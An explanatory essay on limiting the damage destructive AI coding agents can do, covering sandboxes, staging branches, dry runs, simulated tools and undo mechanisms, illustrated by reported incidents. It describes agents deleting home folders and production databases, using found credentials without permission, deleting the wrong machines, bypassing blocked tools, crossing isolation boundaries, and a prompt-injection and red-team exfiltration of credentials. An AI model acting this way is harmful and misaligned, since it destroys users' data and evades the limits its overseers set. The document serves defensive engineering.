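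Other agents have made similar mistakes. Willison (2025) quotes a cleanup command by Claude Code that listed three project folders and then "~/", shorthand for the home folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion it reports to a collision between variables.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare but said they shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode, without a sandbox. The company also acknowledged that prompts urging the model to be especially persistent made destructive workarounds more likely. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* lists the first measures as a revised instruction to the model, a push toward safer permission settings and unspecified extra safeguards.

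OpenAI made more changes in August. According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), Codex now verifies the target before deleting anything, and users can no longer enter full-access mode by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* also lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as $HOME, and further reinforcement learning against destructive behavior. These measures block wrong deletions or make them rarer, but none of them, as reported, makes a deletion reversible, for example by moving the files to the Trash.

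Limiting what an agent chooses to do can't prevent every accident. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one on 4 August, when a Windows user asked Codex to audit the records of earlier sessions. Those records included Codex's own safety instructions, which contained an example of a destructive command. Bash, the program that runs typed commands, interpreted the record as a script, executed the example and deleted the user's home folder. Better judgment about deletions would not have helped, because the agent never decided to delete anything. A sandbox that blocked writes to the home folder would have prevented the loss, because its rules apply to every command, including unintended ones.

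The July reports don't prove that sandboxes work, because they don't include how much comparable work ran with the sandbox on. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) treats them as evidence for sandboxes, stating that no reported deletion occurred behind Codex's sandbox or its approval prompts. Sottiaux's "most commonly" is a weaker claim. Suppose five people report deletions and all five had full access. If the sandbox made no difference and half of all comparable work used full access, the chance of that result would be 1 in 32. If nine-tenths of the work used full access, the chance would be 59%, and the reports would be almost no evidence that the sandbox helped.

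The reports are also a skewed sample, because people post about losing a whole Mac but may never notice when a sandbox has blocked a command. People who choose full access probably also give their agents longer and messier tasks. The better argument for the sandbox is how it works. If the kernel blocks writes outside the project folder, "rm -rf" on the home folder fails. That argument applies to Shumer's files but doesn't clearly apply to Lemos's database, because a sandbox will let destructive tests reach a database if its owner has opened the network to that database and left the password in the project.

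### How boundaries fail in ordinary use

Stray credentials often give agents access they shouldn't have. They accumulate on developers' machines. Apache Magpie, a software project with instructions for running agents securely, lists cloud passwords, server keys, GitHub tokens and a Gmail token among the things a default agent session could leak. Agents sometimes search for credentials themselves. 李 (2026), in *大模型安全拉响警报*, a Chinese news report, describes a case from OpenAI's testing in which Sol couldn't read some cloud files, so it searched for credentials, found some in a hidden cache and used them without asking.

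The model's alignment is a poor second line of defense here. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt that looked like routine setup but also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so nothing about it looked suspicious. Blocking access to either the credentials file or the outside address would have stopped every attempt.

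In a milder incident, Microsoft's agent found a customer's password in a code repository, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The agent had created two new copies of the password, and the note didn't secure either one.

Approving an address can also allow more than was intended. Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload the user's documents through that address to someone else's Anthropic account. The proxy checked the address but not whose account would receive the data. Anthropic now rejects any request that doesn't carry the virtual machine's own token, and it treats approving an address as allowing everything that address can do. By that standard, the sample Codex profile is permissive,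 because it allows all of GitHub's subdomains, including the one where anyone can publish a snippet of text.

An agent may also find a way around a boundary. Microsoft recently discovered that its agent could perform an action blocked in one tool by using another. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating crossed an isolation boundary and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

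Perhaps the most common failure is that users turn the restrictions off. Trębacz and colleagues note that Codex's default limits often make long background sessions impossible because routine network calls have to wait for approval. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a forum post about an earlier model, GPT-5.4, a user explains that the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without resorting to Python scripts. The user switched to full access, and after a day without problems, about 240 gigabytes of downloads, source code and other files disappeared. OpenAI's documentation recommends adding a writable folder or an exception for particular commands, but an irritated user is likely to choose full access because it removes all the obstacles at once.

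A stricter sandbox can therefore be less safe overall. Suppose one sandbox stops 99% of harmful deletions but annoys 40% of its users into disabling it, while a looser one stops 90% and only 5% of its users disable it. If the risk is spread evenly among users, the strict sandbox prevents about 59% of the harm and the looser one about 86%.

Some errors involve only actions the agent is permitted to take. Microsoft had told its agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent recalled a similar case that had turned out fine and shut the machine down anyway. 李's report says that in OpenAI's testing, Sol was asked to delete remote machines named 1, 2 and 3, couldn't find them, and deleted 5, 6 and 7 instead, possibly destroying unsaved work. An agent whose job is to delete machines needs permission to do so, and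 unless someone has marked in advance which machines are disposable, that permission also covers the wrong ones.

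## Staging databases and branches: letting the agent work on a copy

When an agent has to correct bookings or restructure a database, a team can give it a copy of the database that, unlike a read replica, accepts writes. The agent can then delete, overwrite and experiment, and its changes don't affect customers until somebody moves them to production. This works only if the copy is similar enough to production for tests to show how the changes would behave there, and if the agent can't reach production by mistake.

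### The conventional staging database

A team usually fills a staging database by restoring a backup of production onto a separate server, then masks the copy by replacing personal details with invented ones. The masking has to be consistent. A customer who appears in the bookings, payments and complaints tables needs the same fake identity in all three, or tests will fail for reasons unrelated to the change. Most teams also refresh the copy on a schedule, perhaps weekly, to clear out old test data and bring in newer production data.

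When a change works in staging, the team applies the same instructions to production. Copying the staging database over production would erase every booking made since the last refresh and replace real customers with fake ones. For a change to the database's structure, the instructions are a migration, a file of commands that might add a column and fill it in. The agent writes the file and runs it in staging, and the team tests the application and reviews the file. The release system then runs the same file on production, so the agent never needs to connect to production.

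Full copies are slow to make, and restoring several terabytes can take hours. Many companies therefore have a single staging database that everyone shares, and with a dozen agents using it, one agent's half-finished change breaks another's tests. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), which presents a small database for agents, lists the alternatives when lightweight copies aren't available. An agent can snapshot the whole database and restore it after a failure, which takes more resources as the data grows. It can copy some rows into a scratch table and reconcile them by hand, which is error-prone and doesn't cover changes to the database's structure. Or the application can keep its own undo log, which amounts to building a second database inside the first.

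### Copy-on-write branches

A branch is a writable copy that shares unchanged data with the original. This technique is called copy-on-write because the system copies a piece of data only when someone writes to it.

Suppose a car rental firm has a table of one million bookings. Databases store rows in fixed-size pages. If each 8-kilobyte page holds 40 bookings, the table fills 25,000 pages, or about 200 megabytes. A faulty import has added a zero to the price of 200 bookings, so each shows $500 instead of $50. The firm asks an agent to correct the prices on a branch.

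Creating the branch copies no bookings. The system only records a name and a pointer to the existing pages. When the agent corrects a price, the system writes a new version of that page for the branch and leaves the original alone. If the 200 bookings are scattered across the table, the branch ends up with 200 pages of its own and shares the other 24,800 with production. If they are next to each other, five new pages are enough. Ignoring indexes and other bookkeeping, the firm's total revenue would look like this:

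| Step | New data stored | Total on production | Total on the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the branch | A pointer | $300,000,000 | $300,000,000 |
| Correct 200 prices | At most 1.6 MB | $300,000,000 | $299,910,000 |
| Merge | A changed pointer | $299,910,000 | $299,910,000 |

The merge switches production to the new pages in a single step, which engineers call an atomic change. A query that starts before the switch uses all the old prices and one that starts afterwards uses all the new ones, so nobody sees a total with only 120 of the corrections. If the agent had divided every price in the table by ten, the firm could have deleted the branch, and production would never have changed.

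The extra storage depends on how much the system copies at a time. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that work beneath the database and copy storage blocks of 4 to 64 kilobytes. With 64-kilobyte blocks, the same 200 corrections could take 12.8 megabytes instead of 1.6.

### From an isolated run to a merge

Bauplan Labs has built a commercial data platform around branches. The platform is a lakehouse, a system that stores large tables as files in the cloud so that many programs can analyze them. Most lakehouse work consists of pipelines, which turn raw tables into finished ones in several steps.

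Suppose a pipeline updates three tables in order and crashes after the first. Each table is valid by itself, but production now combines a new first table with an old second and third, and a dashboard that reads all three can't detect the mismatch. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Montana and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bauplan prevents this. Every run opens a temporary branch and writes its tables there. The platform then runs data tests on the branch and merges it only if neither the code nor the tests produced an error. If the run fails, production stays as it was and the branch stays open so somebody can inspect the faulty tables.

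GitLake, the layer that makes this possible, is named after git, which does the same for source code. The underlying file format already records a snapshot of a table after each write. GitLake combines these snapshots into commits, each of which lists the current snapshot of every table in the lakehouse (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, *GitLake*, 2026). A branch is a movable pointer to a commit, and a merge updates the list without moving the data files. Since old commits remain, a user can return a table to an earlier state after a bad merge.

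When an agent does the work, Bauplan adds two checks before the merge. In *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026), an engineer writes a verifier, a function that examines the branch and returns true or false. If the branch passes, an engineer reviews the result and approves the merge. The owner can deny the agent permission to merge into production, and the design depends on this restriction because an agent that could approve its own merge could change production with one command.

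Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, tested this on a pipeline they had deliberately broken with incompatible software packages. Agents running on various models read the logs, created debugging branches from production data and attempted repairs. Success rates varied greatly between models. Some failed, including GPT-5-mini, but none of the failures disrupted the lakehouse or required anyone to clean up production. The experiment was a small demonstration by the platform's makers, with one kind of fault, so it doesn't measure how often the protection would work.

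Bauplan's production records are better evidence that the approach is practical. Customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, and 95% of them take no more than about 80 milliseconds. Only about ten in 100,000 attempted merges run into conflicts, though the rate would probably be higher in a booking system. Bauplan's tables are the output of code, so a conflict arises only when two people or agents change the same code at once, whereas customers and staff edit bookings all day.

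Sheng and colleagues expect review to be the next bottleneck. If agents produce 100,000 branches a week and only 1% of them need a ten-minute review, reviewing takes about 167 hours, enough to occupy four people full-time. Reviewers could suffer the same fatigue as users who approve commands, although they can look at the finished tables instead of guessing what a command will do. Bauplan has experimented with letting users query several branches at once, so they can answer some questions without merging.

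### What the formal model found

The platform's designers also checked the rules by describing commits, branches and runs in Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for sequences of steps that break a stated property. It found one in which a run fails after updating its first table and leaves its branch open for inspection. An agent then starts a new branch from the failed one, does other work there and merges it into production. The merge includes the half-finished update, even though each step was allowed.

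Hiding failed branches, as traditional databases do, would close this gap. But it would also stop agents from reusing the correct parts of a failed run. If only the second step of a pipeline was wrong, an agent can branch from the failed run, fix that step and continue without recomputing the first. Sheng and colleagues want agents to be able to do this but leave the problem open. For now, a verifier should check all the tables that the merge would publish, including those the agent didn't touch.

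### How many branches current databases can handle

Besides improving safety, branches let an agent try several solutions separately and keep the best. Ang and colleagues cite a result on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in which this kind of search raised the success rate from 3.4% to 30.6%. This gives users a reason to keep branching switched on, which many sandboxes don't offer.

BranchBench, developed at Columbia University, tests whether databases can handle the branching that agents do. It repeats a cycle in which an agent's program creates a branch, changes its data or structure, runs queries to evaluate the result, and sometimes deletes the branch. The benchmark has five workloads. Software development tries out new features, and failure reproduction replays old transactions to find the one that caused an error. Data cleaning compares ways of repairing bad records, tree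 search explores long sequences of decisions, and simulation runs 1,000 random scenarios side by side. Each system had two hours per workload.

No system finished all five. The two that coped best were Neon, a cloud database based on Postgres, and Dolt, which stores data in a structure modeled on git. (The version tested speaks Postgres's language.) They completed the following numbers of steps:

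| Workload | Steps required | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure reproduction | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Software development | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | 200 |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

Neon gives each live branch its own computing resources, which keeps queries fast but makes branches slow to start. Its cloud service allowed only 20 live branches at once. Dolt runs all its branches in one process. It created branches about 25 times faster than Neon and switched between them about 1,500 times faster, but its reads became much slower as branches and changes accumulated, up to 4,000 times slower in the worst case. Part of the gap in branch creation comes from the test setup, because Neon ran as a remote service and Dolt ran on the researchers' own server.

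These results have limited bearing on safety, because a firm that wants an agent to try a migration before release needs only one branch per task, and all the better systems can manage that. The lack of support for merging is a bigger limitation in practice. Among the production systems compared, Ang and colleagues credit only Dolt with full support for merging and comparing branches. A team using Neon can test a migration on a branch, but must then run it again on production, as with conventional staging.

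### Where a copy misleads

A change that works on a copy can still fail in production. Conventional staging databases often hold only a sample of the data. A command that takes two seconds on 10,000 rows may take over three minutes on a million, or more than five hours if it compares every row with every other. A branch avoids this problem by including all the data, but no customers use it, so a migration that locks the bookings table for 90 seconds delays nobody. In production, at 50 requests a second, the same lock would cause 4,500 requests to pile up or fail.

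Copies also drift from the original. An engineer might raise a limit on the production server during an outage and forget to do the same in staging, or add a column by hand. Regular syncing helps, but Sheng and colleagues point out that it is expensive to maintain and that the two systems still differ between syncs. A partial remedy is to check production's state just before the change. Version 8 of Prisma, a widely used tool for managing database structure, does this. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that the tool stores a marker in each database that records the version of its structure. A migration won't run on a database that isn't at the version it was written for.

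Customers keep using production while the agent works on a branch. If a customer changes the dates of a booking while the agent is correcting its price, the system may report a merge conflict, and somebody has to decide how to combine the two versions. Incompatible changes can also merge without a conflict. For example, the agent might find five cars with no bookings and mark them as sold on its branch while a customer reserves one of them in production. The merge succeeds because the agent changed the cars table and the customer changed the bookings table, but the firm has now promised a car it no longer owns. Short-lived branches make this less likely. It is more reliable to bring production's latest changes into the branch and repeat the tests immediately before merging.

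An unmasked branch exposes personal data just as a read replica does. Masking reduces that risk but makes the copy less realistic. If the masking script replaces every surname with "Smith" or "Jones", tests on the copy won't reveal that the new invoice page fails on names with apostrophes.

The copy may also be connected to live services. For example, a booking database might contain a queue of reminder emails. If the staging application reads that queue and still has the live password for the email service, it will send reminders to real customers. Payments carry the same risk. The usual precaution is to give the test system its own accounts with these services, or fake versions of them that record each message without sending it.

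Even on a single machine, the state that must be copied is spread across several programs. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent exploring a database from a Python session. If the agent branches only the database, the Python session keeps using stored information about the old structure. If it branches only the Python session, its experimental changes end up in the shared database. The group is developing a tool, Checkpoint-lite, that captures both together. In early tests it saved 1 gigabyte of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing method. It can't capture outside services unless their owners offer versions that can be branched too.

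An agent may also behave differently when it recognizes a copy as a test, so good behavior on the copy may not predict its behavior on the live system.

### The live database that became a test database

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, directly to the live database of a personal website and let it fix structural problems on its own. Within ten minutes, the agent had erased the data. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), all 22 tables were affected.

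The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a command meant to compare two descriptions of a database's structure. For some comparisons, older versions of Prisma need a shadow database, a disposable second database where Prisma replays all past migrations to see what structure they produce. The replay has to start from an empty database, so Prisma first wipes the shadow database without asking. The agent had specified the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

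Prisma then rebuilt the tables from an outdated set of migrations. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, lists nearly 130 entries about software tools among the losses, along with users, reviews and ratings. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old migrations didn't include them. The agent stopped, told the developer the database was destroyed and took the blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

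People also make this mistake without an agent. On Railway's support forum, azarapersi's *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* describes running the same command with the same wrong address, and yousefnijim's *Production PostgreSQL data wiped* reports a similar accident with a database of 37 tables. Two more forum posts, yura250292's *Production Data Loss* (2026) and *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (2026), describe the same mistake. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns users not to enter the same address for both databases, since this "might delete all the data in your database".

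The shadow database is a safety feature, since it lets Prisma try out migrations away from real data. It became dangerous because the tool treated whatever database it was given as disposable. A label such as "shadow" or "staging" describes a database's intended use, but the software can't verify that the address beside it matches. Comparing the shadow address with the live one wouldn't catch every case, because a hosted database often has more than one address. The command succeeded because the address came with a password that the live database accepted.

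Separation therefore has to come from credentials. If the agent's session has a password that works only on the test database, and the production password isn't stored anywhere the agent can read, the same command fails with a login error. On a server that hosts both databases, the administrator can limit what each account may do. Prisma's MySQL instructions show how to restrict the rights needed for shadow databases to databases whose names start with a particular prefix. An account with only those rights can't wipe the live database, whatever address the agent enters.

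Prisma has also removed the hazard from its own tool. Version 8 plans a migration by comparing two versions of a file that describes the database's structure, so it needs no shadow database and doesn't connect to any other. Madden, writing for the company, calls such accidents failures of tools rather than of agents. That is partly fair, because people had been making the same mistake, but this developer had also given the agent unrestricted access to production. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program with the production password from opening its own connection and running any command.

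Prisma announced a service for the databases it hosts that would take the password away from the agent. The agent would hold only a token for requesting migrations. The service would either try each migration on a copy of production first or back up the live database before running the migration on it. The token would need a narrow scope, which the PocketOS token lacked.

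## Dry runs and previews: seeing the effect before it happens

A team without a copy of its system can often do a dry run on the live system, which reports what an action would do without carrying it out. An agent about to delete the wrong server then has a chance to catch the mistake in time, provided the report shows it. Many tools have a feature called a dry run, but these features check very different things.

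### Four levels of dry run

Amazon EC2, which rents out virtual servers, has one of the narrowest dry runs. When a program adds the DryRun parameter to a request, EC2 checks only whether the credential permits the operation. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, EC2 always returns an error, "DryRunOperation" if the caller has permission and "UnauthorizedOperation" if not. An agent that dry-runs a shutdown of the wrong server will get "DryRunOperation" if its credential covers that server too, and the PocketOS token would have passed such a check.

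Other Amazon services have an option with the same name that checks more. AWS says that in KMS, which manages encryption keys, it also reports invalid parameters. Kinesis, which carries streams of data, gained a dry run only on 1 September 2026, according to Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature* (2026).

Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, has a server-side dry run that checks whether a request is valid. According to Kubernetes (2019), the server handles the request almost as usual. It fills in default values, validates the result and passes it through admission controllers, which are programs that can change or reject a request. It then returns the finished object without storing it. This catches a misspelled setting or a breach of company policy, but not a request to delete the wrong application, because that request is valid. According to the documentation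 of Knative, a system built on Kubernetes, the dry run also starts no programs and the server contacts no external systems. A request that names a nonexistent program image can therefore pass the dry run and then fail on deployment.

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, creates or changes servers, networks and databases to match an engineer's description, and it can preview those changes first. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform looks up the current condition of the resources it manages, compares it with the description, and lists the changes needed to make the two match. If a change would affect the wrong server, that server's name would appear in the list, whereas a permission or validity check would not reveal it.

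The most faithful dry run carries out the action and then undoes it. In most databases, a program can run a command inside a transaction, which keeps the changes provisional until the program commits them. To preview a deletion, the program runs it, checks how many rows were removed, and rolls the transaction back. Because the deletion actually runs, the database also applies its own rules, such as refusing to delete a customer with unpaid invoices. However, MySQL commits some commands immediately, including DROP TABLE, so previewing DROP TABLE this way would destroy the table.

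### Forty accounts or four thousand

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete 40 accounts whose owners have been inactive for two years. The agent selects every account with no recorded login in that time. This includes 3,960 active customers who sign in through Google, because their logins aren't recorded in the column it checks. A small program between the agent and the database runs the command in a transaction. The database reports 4,000 deleted rows, which exceeds the limit of 50 for this job, so the program rolls everything back.

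Because the rule only compares two numbers, it gives the same result whether the agent misunderstood the data, followed a malicious instruction or mistyped a date. A reviewer who read the command might well have approved it, because it appears to do what the user asked.

The limit has to come from the user's request or a fixed policy. If the agent sets it by first counting the inactive accounts with the same faulty condition, it will expect 4,000 and the check will pass. The limit also has to cover the whole task, or the agent could delete the 4,000 accounts in 100 batches of 40. The row count Postgres reports covers only the table named in the command. If deleting an account also deletes its invoices, deleting 40 accounts could delete 10,000 invoices, so the program should count the rows in linked tables too. To catch the agent picking 40 wrong accounts, the company needs a list of the right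 ones to compare against, because a limit on the number of rows won't detect that mistake.

If the count is acceptable, the program can commit the same transaction instead of running the command again, so the deletion it previewed is the one that takes effect. This suits automatic checks better than human ones because the transaction locks the affected rows until it ends, and a slow reviewer would keep other users waiting.

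### How Terraform destroyed a live course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he describes how Claude Code destroyed the live course platform on 26 February 2026, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and scores.

Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he added it to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He was also working on a new laptop and had left Terraform's state file, its record of the resources it manages, on the old one.

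In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalled that the plan listed about a hundred resources to create when he expected five or six. Terraform looks up only the resources in its state file. Without that file, the plan was accurate given the information available to Terraform, but it treated the running platform as nonexistent. The number alarmed Grigorev, but he had turned off the agent's permission prompts, and the agent started applying the plan while he was still thinking. It had created some duplicate resources by the time he stopped it.

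Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive, replacing the new state file, which listed the duplicates, with the old one, which listed production. It then proposed running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting resources one at a time. Grigorev thought the proposal sensible and let the agent run the command. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, and the automatic backups disappeared with the database. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

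The deletion happened because the correct state file was restored at the wrong moment. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake left the state file missing, which caused the duplicates without destroying the platform.

By then Terraform had an accurate list of what it was about to destroy, and a preview would have listed the production database. Grigorev wanted to delete only the duplicates, but Terraform had no way to detect that. Normally the command shows its list and waits for someone to type "yes", but according to Grigorev's timeline, it ran with automatic approval. He might have missed the danger even with the pause, because he was confident he knew what was on the list.

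Grigorev blames himself, not Claude. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He also turned on a setting that makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the database. Like the row limit, this setting works even if nobody reads the plan.

### Stale plans, missed effects and unread warnings

A preview describes the system as it was when someone requested the preview. HashiCorp warns that other people may change the system before the real run, which could make its effect differ from the plan. Saving the plan to a file partly solves this problem. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, when the user later applies that file, Terraform performs only the changes listed in it. HashiCorp explains that its hosted service never runs a saved plan without confirmation and discards the plan if the state changes first.

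A saved destroy plan could have protected Grigorev's platform. If it had been saved before the agent unpacked the archive, it would have listed only the duplicates, and Terraform would have refused to apply it after the state file was replaced. A plan saved afterwards would have listed the production resources, and somebody would still have had to notice them before applying it.

Saved plans miss changes that don't alter the state file. If a colleague adjusts a server by hand in the AWS dashboard, the plan still looks current. A plan to replace a database also looks the same after customers have added another thousand bookings. Saved plans need to be protected from the agent, because they can contain passwords in plain text.

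Side effects are harder to preview. Some admission controllers in Kubernetes are webhooks, outside programs that the server calls over the network, and any of these might change something elsewhere each time it runs. Kubernetes therefore refuses a dry run unless every such program declares that it has no side effects during one. The built-in controllers needed changes too. *KEP-576*, the design proposal, gives the example of quotas, where each request reduces the remaining allowance. Without a change, dry runs would have used up the allowance on objects that were never created.

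A database transaction has the same weakness. Databases can have triggers, commands that run automatically when data changes. A rollback undoes whatever a trigger did inside the database, but a trigger that contacts an outside service may send a real message during the dry run. A dry run can also miss effects that happen only after a commit. If the company's application emails each former customer after a deletion commits, the dry run won't show the 4,000 emails that would follow.

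Even a complete and current preview is useless if nobody acts on it. People who read long plans all day are prone to approval fatigue, as are people who approve commands. Agents may read a preview's warnings and continue anyway. Prisma reports that a request to change one field ended with an agent dropping 87 tables, because the project's settings pointed at production. Prisma's tool had warnings about data loss, but they were written for people, and the error message included the option to skip them.

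A script can do this reading more reliably. Terraform can produce its plan in a machine-readable format, so the release system can reject any plan that destroys a database or removes more than, say, five resources. The agent must not be able to edit the script or run Terraform without it.

### Simulated tools

Many services have no dry run. A bank may offer no way to preview a transfer, and a smart lock has no way to preview the effects of opening. In such cases, a language model can simulate the tool by writing the response the real tool would probably give, based on the tool's description and the agent's request.

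The idea goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2024 to test agents before deployment. GPT-4 simulated 311 tools in 36 toolkits, and another model judged whether the agent had done anything risky. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which uses ToolEmu in its experiments, lists toolkits for bank accounts, health records, door locks and traffic control. The 144 test cases contained harmless but incomplete instructions, so an agent could cause damage by guessing a missing detail.

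*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that an evaluation with ToolEmu, which simulates tools with a language model, took about 15 minutes, compared with roughly 8 hours in a real sandbox. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found as real-world risks. The other 31.2% were false alarms, which is tolerable when developers are looking for problems to investigate. The figure does not measure how many dangerous actions the simulation missed. Of the 40 benchmarks surveyed, only one relies on simulation by a language model, while 38 run the agent in sandboxes or containers. Li and colleagues also found higher rates of unsafe behavior in more realistic environments.

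Later simulators rely on more than a description. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trains a model to imitate more than 7,000 real services, but notes that the model doesn't reproduce connection failures. *MCP-Persona* (2026) replaces the model's improvised answers with program code based on how the real tools behave, and checks 14 simulated tools from the office application Lark against 50 recorded interactions. The simulator in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) keeps a structured record of the current state and tests its rules before answering. *SynthTools* (2025) repeatedly revises its simulator's prompts as failures appear, then checks some of the responses by hand and uses a language model to judge thousands more.

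A model simulating a tool call can produce a convincing reply and still be wrong about what the call changed. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven leading models could predict a tool's reply and every resulting change, given the call, the exact state of the system and the tool's source code. The models were almost always right when nothing changed, but when something did, they predicted the new state exactly in only 10% to 23% of cases. Allowing them to reason first raised this to between 19% and 25%. In a larger test set, accuracy was 53% to 81% for calls that changed one item and 1% to 6% for calls that changed five.

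Those scores are somewhat harsh for judging a safety preview, because an exact match can require details a model can't know, such as the time of the change. Other errors were more serious. Four models rejected a valid request to add three wildlife observations for invented reasons, such as an invalid latitude, and many predictions reported no change at all for calls that changed five or more items. A simulated preview is therefore a good reason to stop if it shows damage, but only a weak reason to proceed if it doesn't.

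*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rehearses a task in simulation before the agent uses real tools. Rules written in code check the form of each request, and a language model checks its meaning. In one test, Gecko caught every error of form but only 63% to 71% of errors of meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where a tool expected the stock symbol AAPL. Another model then judges whether the rehearsal completed the task. If it did, the agent receives the successful plan as guidance, but unlike a saved Terraform plan, it isn't binding.

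On a set of customer service tasks, rehearsal raised the share GPT-5.5 completed successfully from 85.5% to 87.9%. These figures don't measure how many accidents it prevented. In a separate test, the judge wrongly accepted one in eight failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues recommend a hybrid in which the agent reads real data while Gecko simulates every action that would change it. For a payment, the agent would see the customer's actual balance, and only the transfer would be simulated.

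The prediction is more trustworthy when the environment itself can run it. In *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), an agent plans trips through a simulated city, and the city's software can copy its current state and simulate up to four plans to the end of the day. The copy includes only what the agent could know, such as typical traffic, so an unexpected road closure can still disrupt the plan that did best in the simulation. A bank or an email service would have to build a similar feature before its customers' agents could preview their actions this way.

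Some guardrails now use predictions to decide whether an agent may act. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, try to prevent harm that appears only later, such as when an agent clears old logs and makes a future audit impossible. Their system scored over 97.6% on their safety measure and raised task performance by up to 21.4% compared with guardrails that judge only the current situation. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, from November 2026, reports that giving predictions more influence over the agent did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, the predictions took a lot of extra computing, and some agents completed fewer tasks.

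## Undoing changes: transactions, snapshots and compensating actions

Undoing a change can help even after people have seen the damage, whereas a preview only helps if it reveals the mistake before the agent acts. But the system can only restore what it recorded beforehand, and some ways of undoing a mistake also undo other people's work.

### Transactions

Besides allowing a preview, a database transaction can group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. Suppose a car rental customer wants a different car. An agent has to release the old car, reserve the new one and update the booking. If its program crashes after the first command, the customer has a booking but no car. If the program runs all three commands in one transaction and crashes before committing it, the database discards all the changes, and other users never see them.

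Rolling back a transaction is the cleanest way to undo a change, but it works only until the commit. A person or an automated check has to find the error before then, because the database won't reject a valid command that has the wrong condition. A rollback also can't recall an email that the agent has already sent the customer about the new car.

Agents are also slow by database standards. An agent that spends 30 seconds deciding on each of 20 commands in a transaction could keep some rows locked for almost ten minutes. It is usually better to have the agent prepare all the commands first and a program then run them together, which may take less than a second.

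### Snapshots and point-in-time restore

After a commit, restoring the earlier state requires a copy of it. A snapshot records the state of a database or disk at one moment. An operator can undo a mistake by loading the last good snapshot and replaying the database's log of changes up to just before the mistake. Engineers call this a point-in-time restore.

Suppose the rental firm takes a snapshot every night at 2:00. At 14:05 an agent sets the price of every December booking to zero, and an employee notices at 17:05. Restoring the database to 14:04 brings the prices back. But if customers made 40 bookings an hour in the meantime, the restore also erases about 120 new bookings, leaving those customers with confirmation emails for bookings that are no longer in the database.

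The firm can avoid this by restoring the old state to a separate database and copying only the December prices back. This takes longer, and an employee has to check any price that somebody has since changed for good reason. Restoring data is harder when errors are mixed with good work. If an agent handled 500 bookings over three days and got 60 wrong, no earlier state includes all the correct bookings without any of the wrong ones.

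Restoring data also requires a copy that the mistake can't affect, and PocketOS at first seemed to lack one. An agent's credential should therefore not allow it to delete snapshots or shorten how long the system keeps them.

### Soft deletion

Soft deletion, the method behind Railway's 48-hour window, works much like a computer's Trash folder. Restoring an item affects only that item, so a user can recover one customer's file without changing anyone else's.

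A recovery window for deleted data doesn't protect data that an agent or a person overwrites, as some Railway customers discovered. Recovering overwritten data requires a system that keeps old versions. How much deleted data a window saves depends on how quickly people notice the loss. If people discover half of the remaining unnoticed wrong deletions each day, a 48-hour window would save 75% of the deleted records and a seven-day window 99%. If people instead open each record once a month, on a random day, the 48-hour window would save only about 7%.

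Keeping deleted data recoverable for longer takes more storage, and some deletions must be permanent, such as when a company is legally required to erase a customer's data. Moving files to the Trash also frees no disk space, so an agent clearing a full disk could easily conclude that the deletion failed and empty the Trash too. It is safest to let the agent make only recoverable deletions and reserve permanent deletion for a person or a timer.

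### Sagas

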